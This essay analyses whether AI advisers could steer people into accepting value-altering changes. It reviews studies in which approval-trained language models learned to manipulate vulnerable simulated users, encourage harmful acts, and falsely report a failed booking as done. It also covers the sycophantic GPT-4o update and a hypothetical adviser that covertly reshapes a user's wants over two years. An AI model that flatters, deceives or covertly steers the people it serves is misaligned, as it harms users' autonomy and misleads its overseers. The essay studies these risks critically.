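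The table has no entry for people losing their own values to an AI's. Of the three harms, this one matters most for far-reaching change because it is the closest to having one's basic desires altered. Sharma and colleagues found no sign that it had happened, but their method could hardly have detected it. They could see only one conversation at a time and looked mainly for regret, and someone whose values have gradually changed may not regret it.

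Users can rate a Claude conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret. But users who had taken on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, so an AI company that relied on satisfaction scores would miss them.

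The ratings also let the researchers look further back, at more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They couldn't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss private troubles, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users also have less reason to report them, which makes troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

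All of these rates are rough. The AI's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but severe cases are so rare that a few ordinary conversations misrated as severe could make up a large share of the count. Regret may be undercounted, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. The study also covers only Claude, and the rates for GPT-4o might have been quite different.

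### From a vulnerable minority to everyone else

Lawsuits and news stories can't show how many people chatbots have harmed. Most people who have a breakdown don't sue anyone, and some may never connect it with a chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would have had a breakdown anyway. Once journalists and lawyers are looking for such cases, those breakdowns are more likely to be reported as stories about AI. Better evidence would come from following a large group of people and checking whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the first symptoms.

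Even so, chatbots have probably made some people much worse. In the logs of the best-documented cases, the chatbot reassured people when they were openly asking whether something was wrong. A doctor or friend who answered Wan's worries that way would bear some responsibility, whatever else was going on in her life.

It is much harder to infer from these cases that an AI could persuade most people to accept far-reaching changes. Suppose that ChatGPT had caused every possible case of psychosis and mania in OpenAI's weekly estimate, which is surely far too pessimistic, and that a system built for this purpose were 100 times as effective. It would then affect 7% of users, or 56 million people. That would be a public health disaster, but it would still be far from wide acceptance in most populations and nowhere near irresistible persuasion.

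The 93% aren't very reassuring, though, because they are not people who refused. Nobody designed ChatGPT or Claude to give users delusions or change what they want, and most users ask about things like spreadsheets and recipes. The low rates therefore measure how often such changes happen by accident, not how many people could resist a deliberate attempt. The factor of 100 is also a guess. In the Hong Kong trial, a chatbot designed to get people vaccinated against influenza succeeded with most participants, although they were much less opposed to the vaccine than Ruth is to the implant.

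Who is vulnerable also changes over time. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, often because of isolation, a relationship in crisis or several troubles at once. Many people who are doing well now will later go through a divorce, a bereavement or a serious illness. An AI adviser could be talking to Ruth every day when one of these happened to her. But it would still have to keep her persuaded until the day of the operation, and by then the worst might have passed.

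## Models and trials of repeated influence on what people want

If Ruth's wants changed before her adviser mentioned the implant, the adviser wouldn't have to overcome her refusal or keep her persuaded until the operation. Suppose that for two years it praises her solitary projects, sympathises when friends disappoint her and tells her about people who stopped caring what others thought. None of these remarks is decisive, but by the end the implant may seem like a natural next step. The mathematical limit on persuading a careful listener wouldn't protect her, because it applies only to beliefs.

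The company behind the adviser may not intend any of this. Training makes an AI system produce more of whatever scores well, and part of the score may come from users' approval or from how much they use the system. The system can then score better by giving people what they want or by changing them so that they are easier to please. Similarly, a cook can win compliments by cooking better or by getting his customers so used to salt that other food tastes bland.

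### A model of wants that an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. In the usual model of a machine making decisions, each action changes the situation, and a fixed rule scores every step. Carroll and colleagues make the score depend on the person's "cognitive state", written $\theta$, which includes wants, beliefs and emotions. If the AI takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the next situation is $s'$, the score is

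$$R_\theta(s, a, s').$$

The action can also change the person's state from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and they may then score the same event differently. The designers therefore have to decide which state's scores to use.

A two-step example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that decision. In the first step, which lasts two years, Ruth's adviser either gives her ordinary help or steers what she wants. In the second, it either gives ordinary help again or arranges the implant, which she accepts only if her wants have changed.

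| What the adviser does | Score from Ruth as she is now | Score from Ruth after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help, in either step | 2 | 2 |
| Steering, in step 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Implant, in step 2 | −10 | 8 |

Only two plans are worth comparing, because steering her and then not arranging the implant never scores best.

| Whose judgement counts | Ordinary help twice | Steering, then implant | Winning plan |
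|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's at the time of each step | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 + 8 = 7 | Implant |
| Ruth's at the end, for both steps | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 8 = 11 | Implant |
| Ruth's at the start, for both steps | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 − 10 = −11 | Ordinary help |

Judging each step by what Ruth wants at the time lets the adviser accept a little disapproval early in return for a lot of approval later, even though this method sounds respectful. Judging every step by what she wants at the end is worse, because it ignores her original objections and makes her later endorsement the only test of success.

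Judging by her initial wants gives the answer that most people would probably prefer here. But the numbers could be the same if Ruth were a heavy drinker who wanted no help, and the adviser spent two years persuading her to accept a treatment that she was later glad of. The initial-wants rule would forbid that too, so the scores alone can't settle which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point by retelling one of their examples so that the influence seems welcome, without changing the mathematics.

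Even the initial-wants rule can reward changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI serving that ambition would push him into a poet's life and keep him there, although he would hate it once he had it. Under this rule, the AI would also keep serving whatever the person wanted when it first learned their wants. If the adviser had learned Ruth's wants during a bad winter when she wanted to see nobody, it would go on helping her avoid people.

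Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. One uses the wants that a person would have developed without the AI, which allows for natural growth but gives the AI no credit for helping the person do better. Another forbids the AI to affect wants, which may leave it with almost nothing to do. A third has somebody choose the "correct" version of the person, which requires the judgement that the designers hoped to avoid. The most cautious objective allows only plans that every version of the person would like at least as much as the AI doing nothing. This would protect Ruth, whose present self rates the implant plan far below ordinary help. But it would also block the drinker's treatment, and in many cases it allows only inaction.

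The remaining objective makes the AI look only one step ahead. In the example, a short-sighted adviser would give ordinary help, because that scores 2 and steering scores −1. But if the steering were flattery, which Ruth enjoyed and rated at 3, the adviser would steer her too, and the changed Ruth would want the implant. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gains attention at once but loses trust later. A system that looks further ahead can take the lost trust into account.

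Planning further ahead brings a different danger. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person would on average give higher scores from then on than the unchanged person ever could, a system that adds up scores as they come in will always choose to change the person, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose a day of steering earned the adviser 102 fewer points than a day of ordinary help, but raised Ruth's rating of every later day by half a point. The adviser would make up the loss after 204 days, so it would steer her if it planned for a year but not if it planned for a month.

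The theorem and the examples show that these objectives can go wrong, but not how often they would with real people. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings most resembles judging an AI by what people want at the end, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. The comparison depends on several simplifications, and a rating given straight after a reply would reward flattery much more directly than it would reward a two-year campaign.

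### Systems trained on approval

Training a language model on user approval can lead it to manipulate people even if nobody asks it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small language models that had already had safety training and rewarded them for a thumbs up from users played by other AI models. Some of these users wanted to take drugs or steal, and the trained model learned to encourage them. It also learned to say that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

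Another set-up used by Williams and colleagues is close to the two-step example. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. If they did it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

The models also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them, giving the others proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Safeguards only partly worked. When a second AI removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but started talking users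 out of travelling.

No real person took part, and most of the training covered only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but it became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. Their experiment is therefore evidence that training a model on approval can teach it to pick out receptive people, but not that a model can slowly change what people want.

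In one real case, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead with the release.

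OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company relied too much on short-term feedback and will give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, it could also give a capable system more incentive to change what satisfies people.

Training a model on people's approval doesn't always push it towards taking over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by predicting which ones people would favour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to decide for the user or confirm a dubious belief, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices included about as many harmful replies as a random selection would have. It didn't avoid these replies even though it had been trained on judgements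 of honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

### Trials lasting weeks

The best evidence on how people's wants change with repeated AI use comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults chosen to represent the British population. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about British politics.

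The researchers varied how much the AI behaved like someone seeking a relationship. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly to make five versions, ranging from a cold and formal one to one that joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on scales of 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Average effect of a warm AI (points) | Course over the month |
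|---|---|---|
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Finding it helpful | no clear difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Intending to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

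People enjoyed the warm AI less over time but became more attached to it. Psychologists call these two responses liking and wanting. They also diverge in addiction, but the pattern here is much milder. About 23% of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. Having a warm AI instead of a cold one led to about one additional person with this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the warm AI was combined with emotional topics. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, so it may partly reflect an ordinary dislike of endings.

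Attachment and the wish for AI companionship peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also had another AI rate 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased over that period. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the trial's unmodified model to the version that produced the most attachment.

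Four weeks of conversations with a warm AI made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. Those who discussed emotional matters ended up very slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. Compared with them, only the four-week participants who discussed politics had improved, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

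This is a measured change in what people want, and nobody told the AI to produce it. But people came to want more of the AI itself, which they were already using every day. The trial didn't test whether an AI could use that attachment to make them want something else. In Ruth's case, attachment might matter mainly because it would keep her talking to the adviser and make a threat to take it away more frightening.

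Another month-long trial found that people also became less inclined to turn to one another. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which also describes this trial, notes that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it.

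The participants had ordinary conversations with a general-purpose chatbot that had no instructions to provide emotional support. Shi and colleagues argue that attachment often begins this way, when someone who wants help with an email mentions the quarrel behind it. Ruth first went to her adviser about tax returns and now also talks about her sister. But the participants only said whom they would prefer to talk to, and they may not have seen their friends any less.

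Willingness to take advice also rises with use, at least at first. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day, thought it more competent and became more willing to follow its suggestions. They felt no clear increase in closeness when the AI remembered earlier conversations, and Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made little difference to attachment. Everyone in the five-day study used an AI, so some of the increase over time may have come from getting used to the task and the questions.

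Studies of longer use provide much weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But participants chose whether to use the service, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep using it. About a quarter of those who answered again (108 people) had stopped using chatbots entirely.

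### Whether repeated persuasion adds up

An AI's arguments don't necessarily become more persuasive as people grow more attached to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is the most direct test of repeated persuasion, and it found no sign that the effect builds up. The researchers surveyed participants about basic income each week, and they could not distinguish the covert chatbot's effect from zero in any of the seven surveys. Participants who discussed subjects that gave the chatbot the most openings to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

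This was very little exposure, however. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. When it did, it typically spent 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation. The trial therefore can't show what an adviser would achieve by returning to a subject every day.

In the trial, the covert effect was about three times as large as average among people who had raised a topic in the last 24 hours that gave the chatbot a chance to influence them. This suggests that the effect of each small push faded quickly, though people who raise such topics may differ from others. The covert effect was also larger among people who trusted the chatbot, at 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who got the covert version found it more biased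 and were slightly less willing to keep using it. An adviser that pressed Ruth more often might therefore lose some of the trust it depended on.

The effect of a single attempt at persuasion can last for weeks when people really discuss the subject. In the same trial, some participants were paid to talk about social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgement were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in that follow-up.

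How far repeated conversations could take someone depends on two things: how much of each effect survives until the next conversation, and whether later conversations work as well as the first. Suppose each one moves an opinion by $d$ points and a fraction $r$ of the total survives until the next. The total then climbs towards

$$d + rd + r^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-r}.$$

If 40% of each effect remains after a month, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found, monthly conversations that each have a 10-point effect would have a combined effect that levels off at about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the combined effect would approach 52 points, enough to move many firm opponents past the midpoint of the scale.

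But the formula assumes that the fiftieth conversation is as effective as the first, which is very unlikely. With daily conversations, it would give more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. People get used to arguments, and the best ones usually come early. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) found that over a month of daily AI-made motivational videos, people kept their early advantage over a control group, but the videos added less and less. Only 15 participants were left by the last week. More data may come from *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of persuasive conversations in which the same people returned for several sessions.

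Influence can also accumulate even if people remember none of the messages, because they act on what they want at the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who act on distorted wants end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, but they have not measured this. Suppose the adviser temporarily makes Ruth keener on solitude, and while she feels this way she takes a job she can do alone from home. Her keenness may fade by the summer, but she will still have the job, and an implant that makes long hours of solitary work rewarding will be more useful to her than before.

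## Philosophical arguments on whether such acceptance would be valid consent

Suppose Ruth agrees to the change, whether after one conversation or after years of them. In medicine, consent is valid if the patient can decide, understands the proposal and agrees without undue pressure. Ruth can decide for herself and nobody has threatened her, so a hospital would probably accept her consent. Philosophers have asked harder questions about agreements like hers, and some of these questions apply even if the adviser is honest.

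### Being unable to refuse and being rightly convinced

Someone who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers can't help believing the conclusion, and nobody thinks less of the belief for that. Similarly, a mother who sees her child step into the road may be unable to stay on the pavement, but running after the child is still her own act. So even if almost everyone who heard an AI's case for an implant agreed to have one, their consent might still be valid.

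But there is no valid proof that the primes run out, so a careful reader couldn't have reached the opposite conclusion in the same way. Ruth could ask whether her adviser would have talked her into refusing the implant just as easily. Current AI does badly on this test. Costello and colleagues found that it could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it could lower it. If a system could persuade anyone of anything, Ruth's agreement would not by itself be evidence that the implant was good for her, and would be only as reliable as the system's judgement and goodwill.

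Whether consent is valid may depend on how the person was persuaded. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons, which would permit arguing with someone but not secretly drugging them. McKenna likewise sees nothing irrational in being convinced by an AI's reasons. But this test wouldn't stop an AI from citing only the favourable trials, since each one is a genuine reason to accept the change.

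An AI being right that a change would benefit someone is neither necessary nor sufficient for that person's consent to be valid. If a surgeon tricks a man into an operation that saves his life, the man hasn't consented to it. A patient whose doctors honestly tell her everything they know can validly consent to a treatment that turns out to be useless.

The chance to check and turn back seems a better test. A reader can stop at any line of a proof, look for a mistake and ask another mathematician. Ruth can make similar checks before the operation if she has time and sources independent of her adviser. But she can't turn back afterwards, and she can check the infection rate much more easily than she can find out what living with the implant would be like.

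### Choosing to become a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people facing some choices can't find out beforehand what the result will be like for them. In *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul, 2014), the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, she imagines that the reader has one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and brings immortality and new senses, but vampires must avoid sunlight and drink the blood of farm animals. The reader's friends have all become vampires. They love it and would never go back, but they say that a human can't understand what it is like.

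Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and also changes what they care about most. She argues that nobody can rationally make such a choice in the way people naturally want to, by imagining each future and picking the better one. Decision theory scores an option by multiplying the value $v$ of each possible outcome by its probability $p$ and adding up the results:

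$$\text{expected value} = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots$$

The reader cannot assign a value to life as a vampire. Someone who has never tasted durian, a pungent fruit that people tend to love or hate, has the same problem when choosing between durian and pineapple for breakfast, but a bad choice there spoils only one meal. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, Paul considers the problem "doubly serious" in the vampire case because the experience can also change the preferences that determine those values. The friends' praise is suspect for the same reason, since it reflects what vampires want.

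Paul's real examples include a man born deaf who has built his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. Ruth's case is milder, because she has probably had afternoons when she forgot about other people's opinions and enjoyed working alone, and she can imagine more of them. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, similarly replies that parenthood can be imagined beforehand, for example by someone who has cared for a much younger sibling. Paul answers that parenthood would then not be transformative for that person. Paul's argument still seems strong for mind uploading, which nobody has experienced even briefly.

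Another reply accepts that people can't know what the experience will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, so it is rational to look. Harman similarly argues that a woman could rationally rely on what others say about the value of motherhood. Paul objects that such a person is no longer choosing on the basis of what her own life would be like. That may make the choice less authentic, but it hardly makes the consent invalid, since people validly agree to become parents or to emigrate without knowing what it will be like.

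Reports from other people help Ruth only if she resembles them. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives the example of childbirth. Half of all mothers might call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural might do so. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't use the figure of one half. Similarly, if 95% of people with Ruth's implant were pleased with it, but all of them had wanted it beforehand, that figure would be weak evidence of how someone who had refused it for years would feel about it.

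The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, reformulates decision theory to meet Paul's challenges. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, he uses data on how people's preferences change, then gives a weight to the values of each of the person's past, present and future selves. A simplified example shows how this would work for Ruth. As she is now, she scores her present life at 70 and life with the implant at 20. The changed Ruth would score life with the implant at 90. If her present self has weight $w$ and her changed self has the rest, the implant wins when

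$$20w + 90(1-w) > 70,$$

which means when $w$ is less than 2/7, or about 29%.

The result depends on who chooses the weight. If every year of her life counted equally, forty years of the changed Ruth would easily outweigh the present one, and the same weighting would favor any device that made its owners contented enough. The formal model of changing wants had the same problem when it used people's final wants to evaluate everything. It is also unclear whether 70 from one Ruth and 90 from the other measure the same thing.

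Paul's solution is to ask whether one wants to discover who one will become. But an implant that made Ruth crave approval more would satisfy that curiosity just as well. *Choosing to be changed* adds that this approach, taken alone, neglects a person's moral reasons and her practical identity, which is roughly the set of commitments by which she understands herself. Ruth might reasonably care more about remaining a good sister than about discovering a new self.

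### What later endorsement can show

The adviser may also tell Ruth that she will be glad afterwards. Harman (2009) discusses this justification in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. But people can be glad for reasons that don't bear on whether they chose well. Parents are glad that their children exist, and would probably be just as glad if having no children had been the better choice. Harman discusses the objection that this makes their testimony about parenthood unreliable.

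With Ruth's implant, the operation may itself produce the gladness. Suppose that 999 recipients in 1,000 would be glad if the implant was good for them, and 990 in 1,000 would be glad even if it was bad for them. By Bayes' rule, learning that the changed Ruth is glad multiplies the odds in the implant's favour by

$$\frac{0.999}{0.990} \approx 1.01,$$

which is next to nothing. If 90% of patients were glad after a successful knee operation and 20% after a failed one, a patient's approval would multiply the odds that it had worked by 4.5.

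Regret would be much more informative. In the same example, one recipient in 1,000 regrets a good implant and ten in 1,000 regret a bad one, so one person's regret makes the odds that the implant is good ten times worse. A manufacturer that advertised a 99% satisfaction rate would be emphasizing the less useful number.

Ronald Dworkin allowed that a person's later approval could sometimes justify interfering with them for their own good, but not if the interference had reduced their ability to think critically about the change. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls his limits on endorsement arbitrary. The limit about critical thinking seems reasonable in cases like Ruth's, but it is hard to apply, because an implant might leave her as clever as before while changing which considerations persuade her.

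Some evidence could still count, mainly evidence that the implant can't easily alter:

| Evidence | Why it could count | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Ruth wrote down before the operation | Her unchanged self chose them | She may have left out something important |
| Reports from her sister and friends | The implant didn't change them | They may simply miss the old Ruth |
| Comparison with people whose operation a lottery postponed | It separates the implant's effects from those of wanting one | It needs willing volunteers, unlike Ruth |
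| Opinions of users whose device has been off for months | They have lived both ways | They may crave it as a smoker craves cigarettes |

### Who steers the change

Another approach judges the change by how it came about, rather than by which self is right. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) begins a series of arguments about AI from the idea that human values are malleable. She goes on to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes of value by how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

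In each of Ammann's examples, a person comes to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches one recommended video after another and becomes obsessed with jazz. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between, because Finley never set out to change and the recommendations served a company's interests.

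If an adviser had subtly steered Ruth for two years, her case would be close to Finley's. She could stop at any time, but she wouldn't know she was being steered. If she had instead suspected for years that she cared too much about approval, and had first tried therapy and working alone, her case would be more like Daniel's. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of gradual effort "aspiration". In her view, an aspiring wine lover can act rationally on a vague sense that wine has something to offer, before being able to appreciate it.

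This account is harder to apply to the operation itself, because nobody can change course halfway through. One critic compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous, and argued that they are acceptable if the person would approve both now and after full reflection. Ammann replied that nobody knows what a person would approve after full reflection, or whether there is a single answer. She accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful.

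Another critic rejects the starting point, arguing that people shouldn't want their most basic values to change at all, and that what looks like legitimate change is only a change in the means of pursuing them. Ruth might learn that approval matters to her only because she values friendship, and then care less about approval without giving up anything basic. The critic admits that people find it hard to tell basic values from those that only serve them. This is a serious practical problem, because someone who tried to lock in her basic values at forty could easily lock in a bad habit by mistake.

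AI could also do harm by keeping people as they are. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. An adviser that suggested only hobbies like the ones Ruth already has might prevent a legitimate change.

### Devil's offers

Even if Ruth steered the process herself, perhaps nobody should have made her the offer. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "devil's offers" to mean dangerous powers that a superior mind gives to people who couldn't have gained them alone. He was discussing John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which very intelligent machines will edit anyone's mind on request and the law forbids others to intervene. Yudkowsky objected that people in such a world have to be strong all their lives, because one moment of weakness can ruin them.

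Simple arithmetic supports him. If Ruth had one chance in 1,000 of giving in on any given day, independently of other days, her chance of holding out for ten years would be

$$0.999^{3650} \approx 0.026,$$

or less than 3%. Requiring her to agree again a month later would cut her chance of accepting over the ten years to about 0.4%, if the second decision were also independent. It wouldn't be if the adviser spent that month talking to her.

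Yudkowsky suggested that the more dangerous a change is, the more of the work people should have to do themselves. Someone who wanted to alter their own brain might have to learn the neuroscience first. He hoped that by the time people were clever enough to make such a change, they would also be clever enough to decide against it. Readers doubted this because the ability to recreate a power is weak evidence of the wisdom to use it, and knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to repair one that has gone wrong.

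Several readers preferred safeguards that people could choose for themselves. In Wright's novel, people can appoint someone to restrain them by force if they try to damage their own minds. Another reader suggested copying Windows XP, which undid a new screen setting after a few seconds unless the user confirmed it. Ruth could have a temporary version of the implant that switched itself off.

The comparison fails if the changed Ruth does the confirming, because her implant, unlike a new screen setting, might make her like the change. For this reason, one reader said that trial and error works for most changes to oneself but not for changes to one's basic goals. A better trial would end automatically, and Ruth would decide some months later, once the effects had worn off. She would then know something about what the changed life was like, which also partly answers Paul. The philosopher Edna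 Ullmann-Margalit recommended similar caution with big decisions, for example living with someone before marrying them.

### An adviser that means well

A writer on AI risk argued in 2026 that even a friendly AI, if it were extremely persuasive, could lead humanity permanently astray on questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose a company trains an AI in ethics by having professional philosophers grade its arguments. The training would reward arguments that philosophers find convincing, which may not be correct. Rewarding only proofs would avoid the problem, but few moral questions can be settled by proof. The writer also considered penalising the AI whenever it convinced people of something provably false, but doubted that this would work.

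In Ruth's case, surgeons can count infections and engineers can measure how long the device lasts. It is much harder to check whether she would live better with less need for approval, and an adviser with an excellent record on medical and technical questions may have no special skill at answering that one.

A greatly superior AI might also have options that people can't understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one version, a fungus attacks the colonies. The humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies die. In another version, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood modern physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has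 a meaning, because ants that understood physics would be very different from actual ants.

He deliberately leaves human enhancement out of his argument, but the argument seems to apply there too. If Ruth could understand a proposed change only after undergoing it, nobody could give her the information that valid consent normally requires. She could still agree to trust the adviser, as patients agree to operations they only partly understand. But a patient's doctor can explain the operation to other doctors, who can object. If no human understood the change, only another AI could check it.

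### The case for listening

Refusing every such change would also harm some people. Conitzer's ants die because nobody may do anything for them that they can't understand. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon gives the example of someone considering gender transition, who may not know what life afterwards will be like. If staying as they are means severe depression and a risk of suicide, choosing to transition can be rational. A rule that people may accept only changes they can fully imagine would be cruel to them. Ruth's situation is less serious, but her craving for approval may be making her life worse than she realises, and a wise adviser might see that before she did.

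Trying to stop someone from accepting such a change may wrong them. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (2022) that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become. He bases this right on the value of shaping one's own life, so it is stronger for choices that affect a person's identity more. It protects the choice to go to university more strongly than the choice to try a first cheeseburger. Other considerations can outweigh the right. For example, a friend may justifiably stop someone from cutting off the lower half of their body merely to find out what that is like.

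Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as interference. He told the University of Cambridge that giving factual information when someone asks for it can be justified, but that it is disrespectful to argue as if one knew better than the other person what the experience would be like for them. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* criticises his arguments. His view seems too strict about when people may offer reasons. If Ruth's sister knows that surgeons can't safely remove the implant, she should surely say so without waiting for Ruth to ask.

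Akhlaghi writes about people who try to prevent a choice, so the right he defends protects Ruth more directly from her sister than from her adviser. But the value of shaping one's own life seems to count equally against an adviser pushing her into a change, and in favour of her right to stay as she is. An adviser that assured her she would love her new life would be claiming knowledge that Akhlaghi says nobody has.

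Keeping good arguments from Ruth would treat her as someone who can't be trusted to think. That objection is weaker if the arguments come from a system that could have convinced her of anything, because hearing them would then do little to help her think. It also doesn't apply when Ruth herself decides not to listen, as she might by asking her sister to hold her to a promise not to discuss the implant with the adviser for a year. Her sister would be interfering much more if she hid the trial results from Ruth.

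## Trials of protective measures, and the limits set by laboratories and law

A promise not to discuss the implant for a year would protect Ruth by keeping her from listening. Researchers have tested measures that make a persuasive AI easier to resist while still letting people talk to it. Nearly all of these trials lasted a single session, and none concerned surgery.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest measure is a label saying that an AI wrote the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest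 nothing. The message raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made no clear difference, although nearly everyone who saw it believed it. The experiment could have missed a labeling effect of up to about two points.

Older evidence is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the newer result, because people may call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion.

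Labels probably matter even less in a conversation with a chatbot, because people already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued from facts and hid its aim. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. In every group, at least 98% of people knew the chatbot was an AI.

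A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They didn't leave early, and they argued back more.

Ruth has known for six years that her adviser is an AI, so she would learn nothing from a label identifying it as one. She might learn a good deal from reading its instructions if the company had ordered it to promote the implant. But an AI can also acquire an aim in training, as the models rewarded with simulated thumbs-up did, and she wouldn't find that aim in its instructions.

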